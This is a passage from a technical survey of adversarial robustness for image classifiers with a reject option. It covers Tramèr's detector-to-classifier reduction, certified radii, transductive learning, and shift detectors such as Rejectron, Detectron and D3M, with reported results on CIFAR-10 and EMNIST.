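The robust error with rejection is the share of honest inputs on which the detector fails. A detector gains nothing by rejecting everything, because rejecting an honest input counts as a failure. It can reject an altered input without penalty, even if the alteration is tiny.

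### Turning a detector into a classifier

Given a detector for radius ε, Tramèr builds a classifier for radius ε/2. It handles an input x̂ as follows.

1. Run the detector on x̂. If it accepts, return its label.
2. If it rejects, search the points within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and return the label of that point.
3. If there is no such point, guess.

The classifier's robust error at ε/2 is at most the detector's robust error with rejection at ε. To prove this, suppose the detector succeeds on x at radius ε, and an attacker moves x to some x̂ at most ε/2 away. The search can't come back empty, because x itself lies within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. The search may find a different accepted point x′ first, but by the triangle inequality

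d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε.

The detector correctly labels every point it accepts within ε of x, so it gives x′ the label y. It also gives x̂ the label y if it accepts x̂ in step 1. The classifier can therefore fail only on honest inputs where the detector also fails.

Error-correcting codes have the same factor of two. If a sender transmits 0 as 000 and 1 as 111, the receiver can detect up to two flipped bits but can correct only one. Two flips can turn 000 into 110, which the receiver can tell is damaged but would wrongly correct to 111, the closer codeword.

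A similar construction turns a robust classifier for radius ε/2 into a detector for radius ε. The detector rejects an input x̂ if the classifier gives any point within ε/2 of it a different label. If an attacker moves x by up to ε to produce x̂, the point halfway between them is within ε/2 of both. A robust classifier gives that point the correct label y, so the detector either answers y or rejects. The detector also rejects unaltered inputs within ε/2 of the classifier's boundary, so its accuracy on unaltered images may be no higher than the classifier's robust accuracy.

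The search in step 2 makes the first construction impractical. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and at ε/2 = 4/255 each can take up to nine values, which gives about 10^2,931 candidate images. If the detector is a deep neural network, no efficient method is guaranteed to find a candidate that it accepts. But the construction only queries the trained detector, so it produces an equally robust, though very slow, classifier without any more training examples.

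Limits that hold for every robust classifier, however slow, therefore also apply to detectors at twice the radius. For example, Schmidt and colleagues showed in 2018 that robust classification can require far more data than ordinary classification. Proofs that robust classifiers are hard to compute do not extend to detectors, because a fast detector implies only that a slow classifier exists.

The proof also requires a distance that satisfies the triangle inequality. Some attackers may repaint one small patch anywhere in an image, and the natural measure of such an attack is the size of the patch. Repainting two small patches in opposite corners makes a change that no single small patch can cover, so the triangle inequality fails and the reduction doesn't apply.

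### Checking published detectors

Tramèr used the reduction to check the claims of 14 published detectors by comparing each with the best known classifier at half the radius. Where a publication gave separate rates, Tramèr added the share of unaltered images rejected, the share of altered images missed and the ordinary error rate. This sum is an upper bound on the claimed robust error. For a CIFAR-10 detector by Raghuram and colleagues, the three rates were 20%, 19% and 5%, which implies a robust accuracy of at least 56% at an ℓ2 radius of 4. The best known classifier at radius 2 had a robust accuracy of 10%.

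The results claimed for 12 of the 14 detectors would imply a classifier more robust than any known at the time, though none of their authors had announced such an advance. Tramèr describes the implied classifiers as far beyond the state of the art, but the margins ranged from 2 to 74 percentage points, so some claims were much more suspicious than others. The largest margin was on handwritten digits, where Raghuram and colleagues claimed at least 74% accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 8.9. That radius is larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could often replace one digit with another.

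The comparison doesn't prove that any claim is false, because a very slow classifier might be more robust than the fast ones. Tramèr gives two reasons to doubt this. Adversarial training achieves 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images and fails only on new ones, so the limit seems to be data rather than computing power. The constructed classifier also uses its extra computation only after training, when it can no longer learn anything. A simpler explanation for the claims is that most of the 14 publications tested their detectors on fixed attacks, which try to fool the classifier but ignore the detector, rather than on adaptive attacks, which try to get past both.

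Provably robust detectors show no such discrepancy. The best of these reached 37% on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, and the best provably robust classifier reached 39% at 4/255. At twice those radii, the figures were 32% and 33%.

Adaptive attacks later broke several of the 14 detectors. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that Carlini and Wagner evaded ten detection methods in 2017, and that Tramèr and colleagues later broke all thirteen defences they examined from 2018 to 2020. It concluded in May 2026 that no defence yet combined scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness for the systems now in use.

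Researchers now often test new detectors against adaptive attacks before publication. *GraphRectify* (2026), which transfers detectors from one neural network to another, includes such attacks in its final evaluation. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) train a second network to check the first one's answers and reject those it scores as unlikely. On CIFAR-10, this verifier rejects about 5.6% of unaltered images. At an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, about 57% of the adaptive attacks that fool the classifier also get past the verifier. For an ℓ2 attack, a type not used in training, the figure is about 96%.

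These results pass Tramèr's check easily. An attacker can usually fool an ordinarily trained classifier on nearly every image, so a bypass rate of 57% means that robust accuracy with rejection is at most about 43%. Classifiers had already reached 79% robust accuracy at half that radius in 2021.

### How much the factor of two is worth

A factor of two in the radius can still matter. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) notes that even the best classifiers struggled to exceed 67% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, where the usual radius is 8/255. A detector built from the classifier with 79% robust accuracy at 4/255 would have the same robust accuracy at 8/255, if it could carry out the search.

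That gain holds only if rejecting altered inputs has no downside. Chen and colleagues object that a self-driving car may need human help whenever it rejects a speed limit sign, even if the sign is only slightly altered. They tested CCAT, an earlier training method for selective classifiers, on handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4, its robust accuracy with rejection was 75.5%, and it rejected only 1.8% of unaltered digits. But for 99.3% of the digits, a change of at most 0.02 per pixel was enough to make it reject.

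Chen and colleagues therefore let the loss from a rejection depend on the size of the alteration. The loss is greatest for an unaltered input and never increases as the alteration grows. In the simplest version, a rejection counts as a full error if the alteration is at most αε, for some α between 0 and 1, and adds no loss if the alteration is larger. Setting α = 0 gives Tramèr's measure, while α = 1 makes the reject option useless because every rejection within the radius ε counts as an error.

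Their main theorem shows what happens in between. Take any classifier, and reject every input within δε of its decision boundary. An honest input can then cause a loss in two ways:

- An alteration of at most αε leads to a rejection or a wrong answer. This is impossible if the honest input lies more than (α + δ)ε from the boundary, since the altered input is then still more than δε away from it.
- An alteration of at most ε leads to an accepted wrong answer. This is impossible if the honest input lies more than (1 − δ)ε from the boundary, since the altered input then ends up less than δε beyond it and gets rejected.

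The robust error of the selective classifier is therefore at most the original classifier's robust error at the larger of these two radii. Both radii equal (1 + α)ε/2 when δ = (1 − α)/2. With α = 0 this is ε/2, as in Tramèr's result. With α = 1/2, where rejections count as errors up to half the radius, it is 3ε/4, so the advantage shrinks from a factor of 2 to 4/3. For some simple distributions, no selective classifier can do better.

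Suppose a classifier labels every unaltered input correctly, and each of these inputs lies slightly more than 3ε/4 from the classifier's decision boundary. An attacker with radius ε may be able to fool it on every input. With δ = 1/4, the selective version answers correctly after any alteration up to ε/2, and after larger ones up to ε it either answers correctly or rejects.

In practice, Chen and colleagues use a short attack instead of the exact distance to the boundary. For each input, the system takes 10 or 20 steps to look for a nearby point with a different label, and rejects the input if it finds one. On the digits at radius 0.4, this method has a loss of 9.6% when rejections are penalized only for unaltered digits, and 9.7% when they are also penalized for digits altered by up to 0.02. The same change raises CCAT's loss from 24.5% to 99.4%.

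The improvement on photographs is smaller. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the method has a loss of 42.9%, compared with 50.0% for the same kind of network when it rejects low-confidence inputs. The system searches only up to 0.0055 from each input, about 18% of the attacker's radius, because searching that far already rejects 5% of the unaltered images it would have classified correctly. Current classifiers put too many unaltered images close to their decision boundaries for a detector to use the full factor of two.

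### Large movements in random directions

A neural network turns an image into a list of features and uses them to classify it. A detector can use a limit on how far a small change to the image moves these features. *Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples* (2025) assumes that features move at most K times as far as the input. Under mild further assumptions, it proves that, with probability 1 − τ, the system abstains on an altered training image that would be misclassified, unless the alteration exceeds a certain size.

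In ordinary networks, an imperceptible change to the input can move the features a long way. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2020), in *On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness*, study an extreme version of this problem in which the attacker may move the features any distance, but only within a random subspace. In the simplest case, the subspace is a single random line through the original point's features. The attacker knows the line and everything about the classifier.

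No classifier that always answers can withstand this attack. For any such classifier and any δ > 0, there is a class for which the attacker succeeds with probability at least 1/2 − δ on all but a fraction δ of the honest examples. The proof uses a very large ball around the data. The classifier has to label every point in the ball, so at least one class fills no more than half of it. From an honest example of that class, a random direction leads to a point with a different label at least about half the time.

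The option to abstain changes this completely. Balcan and colleagues label a point like its nearest training example if that example is within a distance τ, and abstain otherwise. To cause an error, the attacker's line has to pass within τ of a training example from another class. In three dimensions, a random line passes within 1 unit of a point 10 units away with a probability of 0.5%, and each further dimension reduces this by a factor of more than ten. In general, with m training examples, n features, an attacker's subspace of dimension k and a distance of at least r to the nearest example of another class, the error probability is at most

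m·( cτ / (r·√(1 − k/n)) )^(n − k)

for some constant c, provided that τ is small enough compared with r. A smaller τ prevents more errors but also causes more abstentions on honest inputs. These remain rare if most honest inputs fall into dense clusters of radius τ/2.

Balcan and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 512 features and attacks along a single random line. An ordinary linear classifier on the same features had a robust error of 100%. With τ = 2, and after removing training examples within 2 units of another class, the method accepted and mislabelled 4.8% of the attacked images and abstained on 3.3% of the unaltered ones. Its robust error with rejection was therefore at most 8.1%. This result depended on features learned with labels. With features learned without labels, the method accepted and mislabelled only 3.1% of the attacked images but abstained on 49.9% of the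 unaltered ones.

Here abstention helps by much more than a factor of two because the classifier isn't given the attacker's line. If it were, it could find the right label by searching along the line for a point that the detector accepts, as in Tramèr's construction. The result also depends on the attacker being unable to choose the direction. Real attackers choose how to alter the image, and the resulting movement of the features may not look random.

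### Detection and mitigation

Tramèr's reduction also doesn't preserve computational efficiency, so it doesn't rule out fast detectors for tasks where robust classifiers are hard to learn efficiently. Bubeck and colleagues in 2018 and Garg and colleagues in 2020 constructed artificial tasks of this kind, under cryptographic assumptions. Tramèr doubts that this matters for photographs, because human vision presumably recognizes slightly altered ones efficiently.

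*A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) proves a related equivalence between detection and mitigation that needs no search and no limit on the alterations. A trainer publishes a classifier f, and an attacker with limited computing power responds with a batch of inputs. In detection, the defender either raises an alarm or accepts f's answers. In mitigation, the defender may also replace f's answers with its own, for example by training a new classifier on fresh data the attacker has not seen. In both cases, alarms must be rare on ordinary batches, and the final answers must be mostly correct unless the defender raises an alarm.

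A detector is a mitigator that never changes an answer. A mitigator can also be used to build a detector, which runs the mitigator and raises an alarm if the mitigator does, or if the mitigator's answers differ from those of the classifier f on many inputs. If f and the mitigator each err on at most 1% of an ordinary batch, they differ on at most 2% of it. If an attack makes f err on 10% of a batch and the mitigator raises no alarm, the mitigator errs on at most 1%, so the two differ on at least 9%. The detector can therefore tell the two cases apart by raising an alarm when the answers differ on more than 5% of the batch. This works because each input has only one correct label, and it fails for tasks such as writing text, where two different answers can both be right.

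The equivalence doesn't make the reject option redundant, because a mitigator may still raise an alarm. Tramèr's classifier must label every input, which is possible only because the alterations are small.

Gluch and Goldwasser call their definition of detection essentially equivalent to that of Goldwasser and colleagues, on which PQ-learning is based. Their conversion abstains on the whole batch whenever the detector raises an alarm. This preserves the bound on errors, but if half the batch is honest, the honest users lose their answers as well. Like TDS learners, their detectors accept or reject a batch as a whole.

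### Why PQ-learning is a different problem

A classifier needs the option to abstain against arbitrary inputs, but Tramèr's reduction suggests that this option helps little against small alterations. These results are compatible because a slightly altered input is always close to the honest input it came from, and the classifier built in the reduction relies on that nearby input to recover the label. An arbitrary input may not be close to any honest input.

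Tramèr's detection problem does not become PQ learning even when ε is large enough for the attacker to reach every input. In Tramèr's model, an altered input keeps the label of its original. If the attacker replaces a photograph of a cat with an ordinary photograph of a dog, the detector must not answer "dog", but it must answer "dog" when the same photograph arrives unaltered. No detector can meet both requirements. In PQ learning, the correct label depends only on the photograph submitted, so the learner may answer "dog" in both cases.

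The two kinds of learner also have different information. Tramèr's detector is fixed before the attack and judges each input alone, so for most honest inputs it must not accept any misclassified input within ε. A PQ-learner sees the unlabelled test inputs before it chooses what to accept, and its guarantee covers only the number of mistakes on inputs like those. In the intervals example, one of the gaps it accepts may contain the true interval, and Tramèr's search over the accepted set could land in that gap and return the wrong label. A PQ-learner therefore doesn't yield a robust classifier, and the reduction doesn't limit what PQ-learning can achieve.

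Both models limit how often the learner rejects unaltered honest inputs, and PQ-learning does so even when hostile inputs in the same batch influence what it accepts. But neither guarantees an answer on a slightly altered honest input. An attacker could change one colour value by a single step in every image of a batch, so that none of them can occur under P. The total variation distance is then 1, and a PQ-learner may reject the entire batch, although a person would see no difference. To guarantee answers on such a batch, a learner also has to use the fact that the alterations are small.

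## Certified radii and advance sight of the test set under small alterations

Learners that use the small size of the alterations can have stronger guarantees than a PQ-learner. In *Reliable learning in challenging environments*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) attach a radius to each answer. The answer is certain to be right if the attacker moved the input by less than that radius and the true rule is in the class. In *Transductive Robust Learning Guarantees*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021) give the learner the unlabelled test set after the attack, and their learner never abstains.

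### A radius for each answer

Like Rivest and Sloan's learner, Balcan and colleagues' learner answers only on inputs where all rules in the version space agree. These inputs form the agreement region. All other inputs are disputed, and the learner abstains on them. For a submitted input z in the agreement region, the learner returns the agreed label and a radius r(z), the distance from z to the nearest input that is disputed or has a different agreed label.

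If an attacker moved an honest input x to z by less than r(z), then x also lies in the agreement region and has the same label as z, so the answer for z is also right for x. A radius of zero means only that the label is right for z itself.

In the earlier threshold example, the largest training point with label 0 is at 3 and the smallest with label 1 is at 7, so the inputs between 3 and 7 are disputed. The learner predicts label 1 at input 9.5 with a radius of 2.5, predicts label 0 at input 1 with a radius of 2, and abstains at input 5.

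No learner can guarantee a larger radius at any point. A larger ball around z would contain an input x′ that is disputed or has the other label. If x′ is disputed, two rules that fit the training data label it differently, and either could be the true rule. The attacker might have started from x′, so no answer at z is certain to be right.

Much other work certifies only that small alterations don't change the classifier's answer. A classifier that always answers 0 has an unlimited certified radius, but it may be wrong on half its inputs.

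The radius also depends on which label counts as correct. If the correct label is that of the submitted input, as in PQ-learning, every answer in the agreement region is correct, however far the attacker moved the input. Loan applications are an intermediate case, because only applicants who deserve a refusal have a reason to alter their data. A refusal in the agreement region is then correct after any alteration, but an approval still needs a certified radius to guarantee that it is correct.

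### How many inputs keep a useful radius

An attack can reduce the radius as well as change the input. If the attacker in the threshold example moves an honest input from 1.5 to 2.4, the radius there is only 0.6, less than the 0.9 that the attacker moved it. For the learner to certify a radius r after any attack of size γ, the agreement region must contain every point within γ + r of the honest input. If the certificate has to cover the attack, r must be at least γ, so the region must extend at least 2γ around each honest input.

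Balcan and colleagues calculate how much of P has such a buffer when the rules are halfspaces whose boundary passes through the origin. P is log-concave, with mean zero and uncorrelated coordinates of variance 1. If every rule in the version space errs on at most a fraction ε of P, the share of P that keeps a certified radius of r after any attack of size γ is at least

1 − 2(γ + r) − (a term of order √d·ε, up to logarithmic factors),

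where d is the number of coordinates. The last term comes from the disputed region. All rules that fit the data have boundaries within an angle of order ε of the true one, so the disputed region is a thin wedge that widens with distance from the origin. Typical inputs have length √d, where the wedge is about √d·ε wide. The buffer adds γ + r on each side, and a strip of half-width w around the boundary contains at most 2w of P.

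Ignoring the last term, the learner certifies at least 80% of P when γ and r are both 0.05. For a Gaussian, the strip contains only about 8% of P, so the lower bound is about 92%.

With d = 100, √d·ε is 1% when ε = 0.1%. The theorem then requires a sample of order d/ε², or about 100 million examples, ignoring constants. But the proof only needs every rule in the version space to have error at most ε, and the classical bound guarantees this with about d/ε examples, or 100,000, up to constants and logarithms.

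These numbers are far better than Hopkins and colleagues' exponential lower bound for error-free learning of linear separators, because a boundary through the mean of P always leaves a substantial share of P on each side, so the sample contains both labels. A boundary in an arbitrary position may cut off only a tiny corner of P, and a learner whose sample contains only one label can't rule this out.

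Balcan and colleagues prove a similar bound for sufficiently smooth curved boundaries when P is nearly uniform on a cube. The buffer term is then 2b(C + 1)(γ + r), where b is the highest density of P and C limits how steeply the boundary can rise. If P is uniform, C = 1 and γ = r = 0.01, this term is 8%.

For halfspaces, linear programming can quickly check whether an input is disputed. Finding the radius is harder because the learner has to search for the nearest point z′ and two rules that both fit the training data but disagree on z′. This problem is not convex, so a standard solver may stop at a disputed point that isn't the nearest. The radius would then be too large, and the certificate could be false. Balcan and colleagues also suggest a faster method, which computes a radius from the input's length and its distance to the fitted boundary. This radius relies on the assumptions about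 P, whereas the exact radius is valid for any P. They leave open how to implement their learner efficiently for neural networks.

### Certain answers under an arbitrary test distribution

The certificates hold for every Q because their proof does not use a distribution. Q affects only how many inputs receive an answer. Balcan and colleagues measure this effect with a coefficient Θ. For each s above ε, they consider all rules that differ from the true rule on at most a fraction s of P. They divide the share of Q on which at least one of these rules differs from the true rule by s, and Θ is the largest of these ratios. With a sample size of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε², where d is the VC dimension, the expected share of Q that receives an answer is at least 1 − Θ·ε − δ.

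Θ can be small even if P and Q have no inputs in common. Let P be uniform on a sphere of radius 1 and Q uniform on a sphere of radius 2, both centred at the origin, and let the rules again be halfspaces through the origin. The total variation distance is 1, so the earlier bound on rej_Q is vacuous. But the label depends only on an input's direction, so the learner answers the same share of Q as of P.

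The bound weakens if Q moves towards the boundary. If the mean of a log-concave test distribution shifts by m, the certified share in the halfspace bound can fall by a further 2m. An adversary who knows the training data can put all of Q in the disputed region, so the learner abstains on every test point and makes no errors.

Unlike a PQ-learner, this learner doesn't need the test inputs in advance. Every answer it gives is certain to be correct, so even an attacker who knows which inputs it accepts can't find a mistake to repeat.

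Its weakness is that no bound on rej_P holds for every P. For example, when learning intervals from an all-negative training sample, it abstains on every new point. A PQ-learner instead allows a small error rate and abstains on few ordinary inputs.

Certainty can also fail when labels are noisy, so Balcan and colleagues describe a version that answers only where all rules with a training error of at most ν agree. If ν allows one mistake among the ten training points, and the next points outward are at 2 and 8, the disputed region grows from between 3 and 7 to between 2 and 8. The answers are certain only if the true rule makes at most one mistake on the sample.

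### Labelling an altered test set without abstaining

Montasser and colleagues' learner has to label every input. Nature draws n labelled training inputs and n honest test inputs from P. A white-box adversary moves each test input by up to γ, and the learner must give it the label of the honest input it came from. The learner looks for a rule h in the class that meets two conditions:

- Around each training input, h gives every point within γ that input's label.
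- Around each test input it receives, h gives every point within γ the same label, whichever label that is.

It then labels the test set with h. The second condition makes the attack harmless. The honest input lies within γ of the altered one, so h gives both the same label, and any mistake on the altered test set is also a mistake on the honest one. The random-split argument from Rejectron's proof therefore applies to the honest inputs. If a suitable rule exists, the error rate is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

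(d·log₂(2n) + log₂(1/δ))/n,

where d is the VC dimension. For d = 10, n = 10,000 and δ = 5%, this is 1.5%. Rejectron's transductive guarantee for the same values allows 17% errors and 17% rejections, although it covers arbitrary inputs.

The threshold example shows how the test inputs help. Suppose γ = 0.5 and the learner receives three test points in the gap, at 4, 4.5 and 5. The training points at 3 and 7 restrict the threshold to between 3.5 and 6.5. The threshold must also be at least 0.5 away from each test point, which leaves only the range from 5.5 to 6.5, so the learner labels all three points 0. With ten test points and a tolerance of 0.2, Rejectron would reject these three, because it doesn't assume that the true boundary keeps its distance from the data. If the only test point in the gap were at 5, the threshold could lie on either side of it and the learner would have to guess.

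The guarantee also holds if the adversary moves the training inputs by up to γ, as long as their labels stay correct. d can also be replaced by a number that is never larger, defined by counting only the labellings that rules can produce with the required margin.

### What the learner gains and what it gives up

Learning to withstand small alterations without seeing the test set appears to be much harder. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro showed in 2019 that every class of finite VC dimension d can be learned this way, but the sample size in their bound grows exponentially with d. At d = 20, the factor is about a million, where linear growth would give 20. Nobody has shown that the exponential growth is necessary. The method is also intractable, and for some classes any successful learner must return a classifier from outside the class.

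In ordinary learning, a method that needs a test set can still be used to classify a single new input. The learner hides the input among training inputs whose labels it ignores, and treats them all as the test set. Montasser and colleagues explain why this fails here. Their guarantee limits the mistakes in a batch that the adversary attacks as a whole, but still allows a few. If only the hidden input matters, the adversary can concentrate on causing a mistake on that input.

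The better bound requires a rule that withstands alterations of up to 2γ. An altered input may lie γ from the honest one, and the second condition covers everything within γ of the altered input. The true rule is guaranteed to meet this condition only if it correctly labels everything within 2γ of each honest input. Inputs with different labels must then be more than 4γ apart, whereas withstanding alterations of size γ requires a separation of only 2γ.

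If no rule is perfect at 2γ, the learner picks one that violates the conditions as rarely as possible. Its error is then at most twice the lowest robust error of any rule at 2γ, plus a term of order √(d/n). This guarantee can be weak. The CIFAR-10 classifiers in the previous section had robust errors of about 21% at a radius of 4/255 and 33% at 8/255. If no rule in the class had a robust error below 33% at 8/255, the bound at 4/255 would be 66%, about three times the 21% of an existing classifier.

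### Why the radius doubles

The factor of two in Tramèr's reduction has the same geometric cause. For both learners, the honest input could be anywhere within the attacker's radius of the received input. Both must therefore account for every point within that radius, including points up to twice the radius from the honest input. The 2γ buffer for certified answers has the same cause.

However, a learner in Montasser and colleagues' setting can avoid the doubling if it has exponentially more training data. The 2019 learner competes with the best rule at γ itself, and it can label a test set one input at a time. Montasser and colleagues leave open whether a learner without the test set could match the new bounds if it also had to compete only with the best rule at 2γ.

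Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Two Heads are Actually Better than One*, reduce the requirement by letting the transductive learner abstain. Their learner fits a rule h and rejects any input within γ/3 of h's decision boundary. Let q be the point one third of the way from the honest input to the altered one, and suppose h correctly labels everything within γ/3 of q. The altered input is at most 2γ/3 from q, so the balls of radius γ/3 around q and the altered input share a point, which h labels correctly. If h gives the whole ball around the altered input a single label, that label must therefore be correct. Otherwise the learner rejects the input.

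A rule with the required property around q exists whenever some rule withstands alterations of 2γ/3, a third of what Montasser and colleagues need. But the learner isn't given q, so it has to search for a rule that has this property around every possible q. Such a rule is certain to exist only if some rule withstands alterations of 2γ. The error bound, of order d·log(n)/n, holds whenever the search succeeds, but the search may fail under the weaker 2γ/3 condition.

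The practical version trains a neural network on attacked copies of the labelled training images and the unlabelled test images, then uses a short attack to check whether each input is near the decision boundary. Palumbo and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with adaptive attacks. A small network reached robust accuracy of 44.8% with ordinary adversarial training, 54.1% with an earlier method that also trains on the test images, 63.4% with rejection alone, and 73.9% with both rejection and training on the test images. A larger network reached 81.6% and rejected 11.1% of the inputs, while the best classifier without rejection at the time had 71.1%. The figures with rejection count every rejected altered image as a success, so they don't show how many altered images were classified correctly.

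Palumbo and colleagues also tested rejection without access to the test set. A small network trained for alterations of 4/255 had a robust accuracy of 56.4% at that radius when it always answered. When it could reject inputs near the decision boundary, it had the same robust accuracy at 8/255, even though rejections of unaltered images counted as errors. In this experiment, rejection thus gave the full factor of two in radius without the exhaustive search that Tramèr's construction requires.

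The combined method requires retraining for every new batch, which takes up to twice as much computation as ordinary adversarial training. Palumbo and colleagues recommend it for applications that don't need immediate predictions and can collect batches about as large as the training set.

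## Building and testing an abstaining neural network

Rejectron is hard to run on a neural network for three reasons, given in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022). It handles only two labels, its artificial data set grows with the square of the training set's size, and it has no protection against overfitting, where a flexible model memorizes its examples instead of learning a rule that carries over to new ones. Goldwasser and colleagues used a simpler procedure in their experiments, in which a single second model searches for inputs to reject. Engineers can implement it with standard tools, but part of the proof stops applying at nearly every step.

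### The procedure and what each step gives up

The engineer first sets aside a few thousand labelled inputs from P and trains the classifier h on the rest. The theorems assume that h fits every training label, which gradient descent doesn't guarantee, and that the true rule f belongs to the same class as h, which is impossible to check. They also assume that the VC dimension of this class is small compared with the number of examples. This is false for most networks, so the formula for ε* no longer gives a useful number.

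The second step is to collect a batch of unlabelled test inputs. The theorems require as many test inputs as training inputs. To cover future inputs, they also require every test input to come independently from the same distribution Q. A live service often has smaller batches, and its traffic changes from one batch to the next.

Next, the engineer trains a second model to output 0 on inputs from P and 1 on test inputs. This is a rough version of URejectron, which chooses what to reject without using labels. URejectron's error bound relies on an exact search for pairs of rules that disagree on many accepted test inputs. A trained network may miss such a disagreement, in which case the bound no longer holds.

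The second model can also be so flexible that it memorizes the test batch and gives a high score to every input in it, including the ordinary ones. One precaution is to split the batch in two and score each half with a model trained on the other half. Repeated attacks still get high scores because copies of the same input appear in both halves.

In the fourth step, the engineer chooses a threshold that only a small share of the held-out P-inputs exceeds, and rejects every input that scores above it. If 50 of 5,000 held-out inputs exceed it, rej_P is at most 1.3% with 95% confidence, whatever kind of model produced the scores. The rejection guarantee therefore still holds, but as a measured bound. The error guarantee is lost because it came from Rejectron's stopping rule, which has no counterpart here, and a threshold set on P does not limit err_Q.

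The last step is monitoring. As with Rejectron, a fixed accepted set gives no protection against an attacker who probes it, so the engineer should retrain the second model on each new batch. If that is impractical, the system should at least have a test that warns when the inputs have changed in a way that matters.

### The letter-recognition experiment of 2020

Goldwasser and colleagues tried the procedure, without the monitoring, on handwritten letters from the standard EMNIST collection. They trained on 56,000 images, 7,000 for each of eight lowercase letters (a, d, e, h, l, n, r and t). They then built two test sets of 48,000 images each, and half of each set was held-out images of the same lowercase letters. In the natural test set, the other half were capitals of those eight letters. In the adversarial test set, an attacker found one misclassified example of each letter and made 3,000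 copies of it, changing the brightness of a single pixel in each copy by at most 4 steps out of 256.

The classifiers were a small neural network, which misclassified 1.3% of ordinary letters, and a random forest (which combines the votes of many decision trees), which misclassified 3.6%. For each test set, a second model learned to tell training letters from test letters. With a suitable threshold, the system rejected few ordinary letters and made few errors on the test letters it accepted. Montasser later added an experiment on handwritten digits and again reported high accuracy. The training set contained only the digits 0 to 5, while the test set contained all ten.

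For comparison, Goldwasser and colleagues trained SelectiveNet, then a leading selective classifier, only on the training letters, with a target of accepting 70% of inputs.

| Test inputs | SelectiveNet's rejection rate | SelectiveNet's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lowercase letters | 21.08% | 0.02% |
| Natural test set (capitals) | 45.89% | 0.81% |
| Adversarial test set (repeated errors) | 24.04% | 76.78% |

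Half of the adversarial test set consists of ordinary letters, which SelectiveNet almost never gets wrong, so the last error rate can't describe the whole set and presumably covers only the accepted inputs in the adversarial half. If so, err_Q over all 48,000 images would be just under 30%.

SelectiveNet handles capitals because each one looks unfamiliar. In the adversarial set, each copy is an ordinary lowercase letter with one pixel changed, so there is no reason to reject any single image. The copies are suspicious only because 3,000 nearly identical images arrive together, and SelectiveNet's accepted set is fixed before they arrive. Every method that ignores the test data has this weakness, unless it makes no mistakes on the inputs it accepts.

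The attack was also easy to detect, since the second model only had to recognize eight images. A more patient attacker could submit 24,000 different images that the classifier gets wrong. At an error rate of 1.3%, finding them would take about 1.8 million ordinary letters. The second model would then have to learn where the classifier tends to go wrong, which is much harder. Goldwasser and colleagues did not test such an attack.

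### Detectron

Ginsberg and colleagues later adapted Rejectron's search for disagreement to neural networks. Their method, Detectron, mainly tests a whole batch of inputs at once and flags the batch if the inputs seem to have changed in a way that could make the classifier h unreliable.

Detectron trains a new version of h that keeps predicting the training labels but disagrees with h on the test batch. With two labels, it is enough to flip h's answers. With N labels, the training target for a test input spreads the probability evenly over the N − 1 labels that h did not choose. The total loss is

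(loss on the training labels) + λ·(disagreement loss on the test batch), with λ = 1/(m + 1),

where m is the number of test inputs. With m = 50, disagreeing with h on the entire batch counts for 50/51 as much as getting one training label right. Rejectron achieved the same priority with n + 1 copies of every training input, and here a small weight replaces the copies. The argument is exact only for a loss that counts mistakes. The smooth loss used to train networks follows it approximately, so Ginsberg and colleagues also stop training if accuracy on held-out P-inputs falls by more than 5%.

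Detectron then sets aside the test inputs on which the new version disagrees with h and trains another version on the rest, up to five in total. It records the share of the batch on which at least one version disagreed. A flexible network can learn to disagree on some inputs even in an ordinary batch, so Detectron repeats this process on 100 random batches of the same size from P. It raises an alarm only if disagreement is higher on the test batch than on 95 of them. This calibration replaces the VC bound and limits false alarms to about 5%.

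A second variant measures how uncertain the combined predictions of h and the new versions are, and usually detects more. The table gives its detection rates on three shifts that lowered the original classifier's accuracy, with the best result of any earlier method in parentheses.

| Shift | 10 test inputs | 20 test inputs | 50 test inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly collected photographs (CIFAR-10.1) | 35% (33%) | 56% (52%) | 92% (74%) |
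| Tissue slides from other hospitals (Camelyon17) | 97% (42%) | 100% (62%) | 100% (89%) |
| Heart disease records from other hospitals | 45% (15%) | 88% (51%) | 100% (98%) |

The advantage is large for tissue slides and heart records when the batch is small. For photographs, the difference at ten inputs is within the margin of error. As Ginsberg and colleagues added versions, accuracy rose on the photographs that every version agreed on, which is some evidence that the same models can also reject individual inputs.

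An alarm means that other classifiers fit the training data about as well as h and disagree with it on the new inputs, but it doesn't prove that h is wrong. Detectron can also miss a harmful shift if the type of model is too simple to express the relevant disagreement. If the new versions are trained for too long, they disagree with h on every input of every batch, so ordinary and shifted batches look the same.

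Detectron needs the training data each time it runs, which may be a problem for a hospital that must not keep patient records on the device. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) avoids this with a method called D3M. It trains a classifier whose last layer produces a range of plausible outputs for each input, draws many variants from that range, and records the largest disagreement with the average prediction. After deployment, D3M only has to compare this disagreement with the values it recorded on ordinary batches.

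D3M detected the shift in 89% of ten-image batches of tissue slides and in 74% of 50-image batches of the new photographs. Comparing these figures with Detectron's slightly favors D3M, because Nguyen and colleagues allowed D3M a false-alarm rate of 10% but reused Detectron results obtained at 5%. On heart records, D3M's detection rate with 20 inputs varied widely between runs, averaging 25% with a standard deviation of 28 points. It did better on hospital records, with a classifier trained on data from before 2018 to predict deaths within 14 days. The classifier's accuracy barely fell in later years, and D3M rightly raised few alarms.

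### Selective classification under shift since 2025

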